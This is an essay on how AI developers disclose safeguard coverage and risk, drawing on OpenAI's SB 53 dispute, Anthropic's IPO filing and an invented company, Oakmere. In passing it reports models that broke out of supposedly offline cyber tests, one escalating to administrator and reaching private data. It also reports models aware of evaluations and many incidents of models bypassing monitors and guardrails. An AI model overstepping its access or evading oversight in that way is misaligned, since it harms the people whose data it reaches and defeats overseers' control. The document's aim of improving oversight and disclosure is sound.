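OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. The safeguards were meant to protect against misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long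 periods. It didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

California's attorney general is not known to have brought a case over the complaint. If he did, he would have to consider separately whether OpenAI followed its own framework, as it stood when the company released the model, and whether OpenAI misled anyone about following it. A sincere and reasonable misreading of the framework would be a defence on the second question. Calvin thought the wording was clear, and criticised OpenAI for calling it ambiguous when it could have updated the framework before the release.

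Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had knowingly released unsafe products to the public. Mother Jones reported in September that he had also sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. His allegation, as reported, is about the products themselves, so a win for the state would not necessarily mean that OpenAI had made misleading claims about their safety. The court is not known to have ruled on the injunction or the main claim.

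At the end of September, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating the industry. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the inquiry includes Anthropic, and Axios wrote that it had begun weeks earlier and concerned AI safety. The FTC could use the investigation to compare companies' promises with their internal records. The agency hasn't publicly accused any of them of deception, and the investigation could end without a case.

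### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The SEC had declared its registration statement effective the day before, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026). This allowed Anthropic to sell the shares but did not mean the SEC had approved its safety claims. Section 11 applies to the final text of the registration statement. Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November, so some wording quoted in October may have changed.

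Anthropic's IPO filing, made public on 26 October, devoted about 94 pages to risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An earlier draft devoted about 80 of its 261 main pages to them. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, compared that draft with the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June. They counted about 38 pages of risks out of 277 in SpaceX's prospectus. A longer risk section isn't necessarily more candid, because listing many risks also helps protect a company from lawsuits. IPO specialist Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks when they go public (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

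Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment, and may miss subtle misbehaviour even where it runs, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The company also warned that customer verification varies by access channel, and that safeguards such as classifiers may be "circumvented, outdated or inadvertently disabled", according to NDTV Profit. An investor who read these passages would know that protection was uneven, but not which products had less of it.

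The warning that safeguards *may* be inadvertently disabled needs particular care, because Anthropic had already disabled its blocking classifiers by mistake on the contractor platforms for eleven months. In 2023, a federal appeals court in California let investors proceed with a claim against Facebook over a similar warning. Facebook had told them that outsiders could misuse its users' data, and the investors alleged that it already knew this had happened. The court ruled that describing a known event as a mere possibility could mislead investors. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the appeal in 2024 without ruling on that question.

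Anthropic has a better defence than Facebook had, because it disclosed the contractor gap in August. A buyer who knew about the gap couldn't recover losses over it under Section 11, and a court might find that the public report had already corrected any false impression. But many people who buy shares never read a 186-page risk report. Anthropic could have removed most of the doubt by describing the gap next to the warning. NDTV Profit's account of the filing does not mention the contractor platforms, though it covers only five of the risks.

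Anthropic did disclose that four models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, in sessions with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. One early model used a password it had found to become an administrator, change settings and reach a person's private information. The company blamed the open connection on a mistake by an outside testing partner. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed delaying the training of a new model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft. Investors who read these disclosures could see that some of the dangers were no longer hypothetical.

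Anthropic also warned investors about the limits of its safety tests. Wang and Soni quote it as saying that models may be aware of its evaluations, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that its models sometimes develop unexpected abilities that nobody discovers until after release. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a similar passage, in which Anthropic warned that it might then have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model "at significant expense". These warnings would help Anthropic defend a rating such as "low", because it told investors that its tests might miss something, but they would not excuse omitting a gap it already knew about.

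Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Nolan calls its warnings perhaps the wildest any company has made before going public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" and treated problems with its models' goals as routine. Both can be fair, since a warning can be extraordinary for a prospectus and still weaker than what the company's own researchers say.

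In the draft, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" but, according to Wang and Soni, did not disclose how much it spent on it. It had reported elsewhere that safety work accounted for about 6% of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. Under *Macquarie*, omitting the spending figure is not enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b). Investors would have to show that "resource-intensive" was a half-truth without the figure, which would be difficult because work can be expensive and still be a small share of a large budget.

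A Section 11 claim would also require a loss. The law limits damages by the offering price, here $83. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, so people who bought in the offering had no loss then. The shares later fell below $83 in premarket trading. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that this happened on the day Axios reported warnings from staff that unreleased models were too dangerous to release. The timing doesn't establish that the report caused the fall, and Anthropic could reduce any damages by showing that something else did, such as wider doubts about AI shares.

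People who bought on the market would also have to prove that their shares came from the offering. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that investors can sue under Section 11 only over shares sold under the registration statement they are challenging. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Once those shares mix with the 980 million from the offering, an ordinary buyer may be unable to prove where theirs came from.

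## What should a portfolio report contain, and what may it withhold?

A portfolio report would show which of a company's products have less protection, something readers could not tell from Anthropic's share filing. It would list every deployment surface and its safeguards, and rate the risk of each surface and of the company as a whole. Developers already publish some of this in system cards and risk reports, and companies in other fields fill in similar forms.

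### The list of surfaces

The report should begin with an inventory, because every later percentage and rating depends on it. A workable rule is to include every way a person or program can send a model a request or obtain its weights, whoever that person works for.

The Global Reporting Initiative, or GRI (2018), which writes standards for companies' sustainability reports, faced a similar problem with workplace safety. Its standard 403 requires companies to count both employees and other workers "whose work and/or workplace is controlled by the organization", such as agency staff and contractors. A comparable rule for AI would cover contractor platforms, because the developer decides which models run there, even if outside vendors employ the workers.

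The list should also cover internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or testing other models. The paper includes models that customers can also use, which earlier definitions left out. One model may therefore need two entries, as a product and as an internal tool.

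Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company has at any one time, but gave this lower priority than what the models do, how independently they work and how staff monitor them. Those questions are better for judging a known deployment, but the count helps more in finding a forgotten one because a checker can compare it with other records.

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has a table showing which of three security and privacy audit programmes cover each of eight enterprise products and programmes. The audits don't address misuse, but a developer could use the same layout to show which products its classifiers and monitoring cover.

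### Safeguards and the people who run them

Each entry should name the safeguards that run on that surface, so that readers don't assume a safeguard applies everywhere a model is used, as Anthropic's February table of models and safety levels implied. For internal use, Charnock and colleagues would also have the company report which worrying behaviours it monitors, how it plans to respond, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

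The entry should also state who runs each safeguard. Business software companies address this question in SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant examines a company's safeguards, or "controls", under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). These reports have a narrow, explicit scope. For example, the auditor's statement in OneTrust's *OT 2025 SOC 2 Type 2 Report* covers only the OneTrust Platform from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025.

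A SOC 2 conclusion can also depend on other companies. ANS (2025), an IT provider, stated that its controls gave reasonable assurance only if certain controls at its suppliers and customers also worked. AI developers rely on customers in the same way. Meta tested Muse Glimmer with filters that people who download the model may not install, so a portfolio report should mark those results as conditional on the filters.

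A company may leave a supplier's controls out of a SOC 2 examination, an approach accountants call a carve-out. The auditor must then judge whether the company monitors the supplier properly, according to *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, by the accounting firm Schneider Downs. Under the alternative "inclusive" method, the auditor also tests the supplier's controls.

The AICPA's examination of a whole organisation's cybersecurity is stricter. The organisation must describe all the controls in its programme, including those that third parties operate, according to a comparison on the US Department of Labor's website (2022). AI developers could adopt the same distinction. A developer can leave other surfaces out of a claim about one product if it names them, but it shouldn't leave any out when it rates its "activities as a whole".

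### Coverage and exemptions

GRI's disclosure 403-8 is a good model for reporting coverage. A company with a recognised health and safety system must report the number and percentage of workers covered by the system, by a system that has been internally audited, and by one that has been externally audited or certified. It must also state "whether and, if so, why any workers have been excluded", and which types of worker.

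Those requirements prevent several errors by showing readers what total the percentage is based on, how many people it leaves out, and how much of the coverage anyone has checked. GRI also lets companies report whether the workers without coverage face a high risk of injury. AI developers should have to report the equivalent, since a small group without a classifier may account for much of the danger. But 403-8 measures how many workers a safety system covers, not how safe they are, and coverage figures for AI have the same limit.

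The report needs a separate field for exemptions, because readers will otherwise assume that exempt customers have the same safeguards as everyone else using the product. The company can withhold the customers' names and instead say how many people are exempt, what kind of work they do, which safeguard they lack and who vetted them.

Some special arrangements may need a separate row. Mother Jones, citing the Intercept, reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a custom tool with "minimal refusal rates". If a developer agreed to such a request, the tool would differ from the public product in both its refusals and its filters, so it would count as a different surface in the report.

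### Durability and testing

A company should label each safeguard as removable by users, temporary, or lasting until the company openly ends it. For a temporary safeguard, the company should give an end date and say what will replace it, so that nobody relies on it after it ends. If the company doesn't know the end date, it can give a date for reviewing the safeguard.

The date of the last test keeps readers from treating old evidence as current, but the report should also describe the test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring such descriptions in papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers who claim that a frontier model is safe enough would have to state which version they tested, in what environment, which parts of the safety system were running, and how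 uncertain the results are. A claim that left any of this vague would count as "scope-limited".

The most important detail in a portfolio report is how the test request reached the model, including the settings it carried. A test with ordinary customer settings gives no evidence that the safeguard works for contractors whose requests carry a different setting. Even a test with the contractors' setting shows only that the safeguard worked that day. By contrast, SOC 2 Type 2 reports, such as those of ANS and OneTrust, cover how controls operated over a whole year.

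### Ratings, expiry and corrections

A portfolio report should rate each surface as well as the whole portfolio, so that readers don't apply the company's average to its weakest product. Readers can also check whether the ratings are consistent. If they all measure the chance of contributing to the same catastrophe, the overall rating can't be lower than the highest rating for a single surface, because the total includes that surface. For harm to individual users, the company should also give the risk per user.

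Readers also need to know when a rating stops applying. Anthropic (2025) dealt with this in a pilot report on sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a catastrophe. It rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 as very low but not negligible, listed the claims behind this rating, and gave examples of events that would cast doubt on each claim.

One such event was a new model with gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in computing power. Another was deploying a model in a setting where it could plausibly cause one of the catastrophes in the report but fewer than 25 technical staff had a meaningful view of its behaviour. Almost any newly fine-tuned model in wide use would need at least a partial new audit, unless it was a small patch that used less than 5% of the earlier model's fine-tuning compute and that Anthropic did not expect to change the model's behaviour.

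Under these rules, Anthropic judged that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. It finalised the report on 26 October 2025, two months after the cutoff for most of its evidence, and readers could see that the rating did not extend to those newer models.

A portfolio report should also make its rating depend on conditions about surfaces. For example, the rating could lapse whenever the company finds a surface that lacks a safeguard the rating depends on. This rule would have required Anthropic to withdraw its February rating once it learned of its contractor gap, months before the August report, though it would not have revealed the gap.

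The last field corrects earlier reports by stating what was wrong, for how long, and how the correction changes the rating. SOC 2 reports contain something similar. According to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), companies must describe their main commitments to customers and certain incidents, so a customer can compare the two.

Developers should publish corrections without waiting for the next full report. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting on internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use changes significantly. They also endorse matching each report's length to how much has changed, so a quarter with few changes would need little more than a confirmation.

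### An invented company

Oakmere is an invented company with two models. Heron is its most capable product, and Wren is a small open-weight model. The table is Oakmere's complete report on biological misuse as of 30 November 2026, and the traffic figures are for November.

| Surface | Who can use it | Traffic the blocking classifier covers | Durability of the main safeguard | Exemptions | Last tested | Risk |
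|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app (Heron) | 20 million people | All 600 million exchanges | Lasting | None | 18 November, by Oakmere and an outside tester | Low |
| API (Heron) | 400,000 customers | 380 million of 390 million exchanges (97.4%) | Lasting | 1,200 researchers at three organisations, vetted by Oakmere | 18 November, by Oakmere | Low |
| Contractor platform (Heron) | 6,000 people, vetted by vendors | None of 2 million exchanges; a keyword filter checks them all | Temporary: a classifier will replace the filter by 31 January 2027 | None from the filter | 2 November, by Oakmere | Moderate |
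| Internal use (Heron and an unreleased model) | 900 employees | None of 8 million exchanges; staff monitor the logs | Lasting | None from monitoring | 9 November, by Oakmere | Low |
| Downloadable weights (Wren) | Anyone; 150,000 downloads so far | None; refusal training only | Removable | Not applicable | 4 June, by Oakmere, with refusals removed | Low, because Wren lacks the ability to help much |

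Oakmere's classifier covers 98% of the exchanges on the surfaces Oakmere runs (980 million of a billion). Oakmere has tested the classifier everywhere it runs, but the outside tester checked only the app, which has 60% of the traffic. These figures exclude downloaded copies of Wren, whose use Oakmere can't measure.

The report also includes a correction: "In August we listed the contractor platform as having the classifier. It had been off there since 3 June. We discovered this on 14 October, added the keyword filter the next day and withdrew our overall rating of 'low' on 16 October. The rating is now 'moderate'."

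The contractor platform has 0.2% of Oakmere's traffic, but it determines the overall rating. Wren's safeguards are the easiest to remove, yet its rating is lower because Oakmere tested it without them and found that it had little dangerous ability. A reader who saw only the 98% figure would not have guessed either result.

In August, Oakmere's headline was: "Industry-leading safeguards protect our models, and we rate the overall risk as low." An accurate version is still short:

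"Our biological classifiers run on our public app and for nearly all API customers. They do not run on our contractor platform, during internal use or on downloaded copies of Wren. We rate the overall risk as moderate."

The new headline leaves out "industry-leading", a claim readers can't check. It also leaves out the 98%, because people who intend misuse can choose which product they use. The exact figures and the number of exempt researchers (1,200) can stay in the table.

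### When a weak surface should stay unnamed

The row about contractors could help an attacker. Someone seeking help with a biological attack would learn that a job with one of Oakmere's vendors gives access to a model whose only safeguard until January is a keyword filter.

Secrecy helps less when attackers could find the weakness anyway. Reporters found gaps in Grok's new restrictions the morning after X announced the restrictions, so hiding such gaps would have protected few people. Secrecy protects a contractor platform better because attackers can't easily test it. But journalists and researchers can't either, so the public has to rely on the company's own claims about its safety.

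A company can often disclose that a safeguard is missing without explaining how to exploit the gap. Charnock and colleagues distinguish training that shapes a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch violations. The training is generally safe to describe, but details of the safeguards can reveal weaknesses. Oakmere has no reason to publish the filter's keyword list, failure rate or vendor names.

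If naming the platform is itself too risky, Oakmere has four options.

| Approach | What the public could read in October | Who would know the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Delay until repair | "We have withdrawn our August rating and will explain why by 31 January" | Oakmere |
| Reporting by category | "A non-public surface with 1,000 to 10,000 users lacks our main classifier" | Oakmere |
| Confidential report to a regulator | "We have reported a gap in our safeguards to the authorities" | Oakmere and officials |
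| Review by outsiders who see everything | "Independent reviewers have read the full report and agree with our redactions" | Oakmere and the reviewers |

Security researchers often delay publishing a software flaw so that the maker can repair it. Oakmere can reasonably delay disclosing its gap because it has a repair planned, but the deadline should be firm. Otherwise the company could keep the gap secret indefinitely by putting off the repair. This reason for delay doesn't apply to a weakness in downloaded weights, which the developer can't repair. It also doesn't justify leaving a wrong rating in place, since withdrawing the rating gives an attacker very little useful information.

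Reporting by category gives readers a rough idea of the size of the problem. GRI allows companies with many sites to group some disclosures this way. But Oakmere has only two non-public surfaces, so an attacker might guess which one is weak. A company with twenty could more easily hide the weak one.

A regulator can ask follow-up questions and compare companies. California already receives confidential summaries of the risk from internal use, and Charnock and colleagues suggest giving regulators more detail than the public gets. They acknowledge that companies may still worry that officials will think badly of weak practices, but expect the benefit of finding weaknesses early to outweigh that concern. But confidential reports do little for customers or outside specialists, who can't respond to a gap they don't know about.

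Outside reviewers can judge whether a company's redactions are justified. Anthropic redacted text from its pilot report because publishing it would increase the risk of misuse, or because it was commercially sensitive and of too little benefit to the public. METR and an internal team that stress-tests Anthropic's safety work saw all the redacted text, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. A second opinion is especially useful on commercial redactions, because the company is weighing its own interests against the public's.

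Reviewers can also find faults that the company has missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. They also report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

The main difficulty is finding independent reviewers. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that few people are qualified and that some of them have ties to the companies. They propose that a panel of unaffiliated academics and staff from government AI safety institutes review the most sensitive evidence in conference papers. Members would serve three-year terms and would not review a paper if they had worked with its authors in the past five years.

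Vishwarupe and colleagues would weaken a claim if nobody outside the company may see the evidence for it, which they call "right-scaling". The claim could appear as background but could not support a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold. GRI has a related rule that a company must identify any required information it can't report and give a reason.

Under these rules, Oakmere could withhold details of the contractor platform, but its company-wide rating would have to account for the platform. Oakmere could withdraw the current rating immediately, inform a regulator, let reviewers check the full table, and name the platform after repairing it. Until then, its headline could read: "Our safeguards do not run on all our non-public surfaces or on downloaded copies of Wren. We rate the overall risk as moderate."

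A company may issue public and restricted versions of the same report. OpenAI's public website lists the products its SOC 2 audit covers, but OpenAI gives the latest report only to customers with an account on its trust portal.

### What may outsiders demand?

Companies and their critics disagree about what a report should contain and what it may withhold. In a letter of 2 September 2026, congressman Greg Casar listed questions that he said Anthropic had not fully answered about its models' attacks on outside organisations. The letter gives only his side, but the questions show how different demands for disclosure can be.

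Casar asked which period, models and types of test were included in the 141,006 runs Anthropic had reviewed, and whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Readers need the answers to interpret the figure, and publishing them would help attackers very little. thezvi had mistakenly described 141,006 as the number of times models had unintended internet access. The question about other incidents was also fair, because Anthropic's share filing later described unauthorised access by four models, one more than it had disclosed in July.

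Other requests carry more risk. Casar wanted the logs, the models' instructions and reasoning, and a description of the internal systems a compromised model could reach. Logs of a real break-in may contain passwords, personal information or a working method of attack, and a list of reachable systems would help a thief. A regulator or an independent reviewer can examine this material without making it public.

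In its reply, Anthropic wrote that its production safeguards "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar's best argument for releasing the logs is that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this claim without them. Anthropic had committed to an independent review by METR, which could test the claim if it saw the logs. Until that happened, Anthropic could describe its safeguards but should not have presented their success as established.

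Casar also pointed out that OpenAI had published a full technical report on its own incident on 26 August, and asked Anthropic to commit to one of similar depth. The comparison is reasonable because OpenAI's report suggests that a company can explain such a failure in detail without publishing everything. In his letter, he also asked whether Anthropic would guarantee that nothing similar would happen again. Congress can debate that demand, but a company could publish a complete and accurate report without meeting it.

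### Practical objections

Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to compile its inventory and reconcile conflicting records. Later reports should take less effort because they can reuse system cards, test results and confidential filings. But the researchers didn't measure the effort involved, and a company with hundreds of small surfaces could face a lot of work. It could group surfaces that have the same users, vetting and safeguards, and report each group in one row.

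A company can manipulate its report through how it groups surfaces. If Oakmere merged its contractor platform with its API, the classifier would cover 96.9% of the combined traffic, compared with 97.4% for the API alone. Almost nobody would notice the difference, and the row with the moderate rating would disappear. If small surfaces were exempt from reporting, Oakmere could instead split its 6,000 contractors among ten platforms of 600 people each. Two rules would prevent most of this manipulation. A company should report surfaces separately whenever their main safeguard or vetting differs, and it should apply any size threshold to the combined size of similar surfaces.

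A company could also fill in every field without making anything safer. It could write "Classifier: yes" even if the classifier barely works. Requiring a recent test, run through the same route that real users take, makes the answer harder to fake. But a company could still look good by choosing easy tests, so an outsider should choose at least some of the tests.

Companies that disclose incidents candidly may look worse than those that don't. Mother Jones reported in September that OpenAI had recently disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. It also cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. According to Axios, most of the test results were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm. A company's published count therefore depends heavily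 on how hard it looks for incidents and how many it chooses to disclose. GRI warns that a rise in reported injuries may simply mean that a company has become better at recording them.

Charnock and colleagues also warn that public disclosure can discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. Confidential review would reduce this effect. A common format would also help, because readers would notice if one company left a row blank where another admitted a weakness.

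None of this helps with a gap that the company doesn't know about. Oakmere can list only the surfaces it remembers, so an independent checker needs records that the report's writers did not prepare.

The simplest check is to compare totals. If Oakmere's servers handled 1.05 billion exchanges in November, but the four surfaces it runs account for only 1 billion, somebody has to explain the other 50 million. At a very large company, though, a forgotten surface could be too small to show up in the total. Anthropic's contractors generated about 12 million exchanges a month, which might have been a tiny share of its traffic. The checker should therefore also trace every access key to a listed surface and look for requests that reached a model but have no classifier record. The search for missing records could have found Anthropic's gap, because the flag stopped the classifiers from recording anything.

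Such checks would also catch most attempts to hide a weak surface by merging or dividing rows, since the checker could group the same records differently. They would do less to prevent box-ticking, because an inventory can be complete even if the safeguards it lists work badly. They would add to the cost of reporting and might make it somewhat fairer to candid companies, but only if their rivals had to undergo the same checks. They can't account for stolen or downloaded weights, because running those elsewhere leaves no record on the developer's servers.
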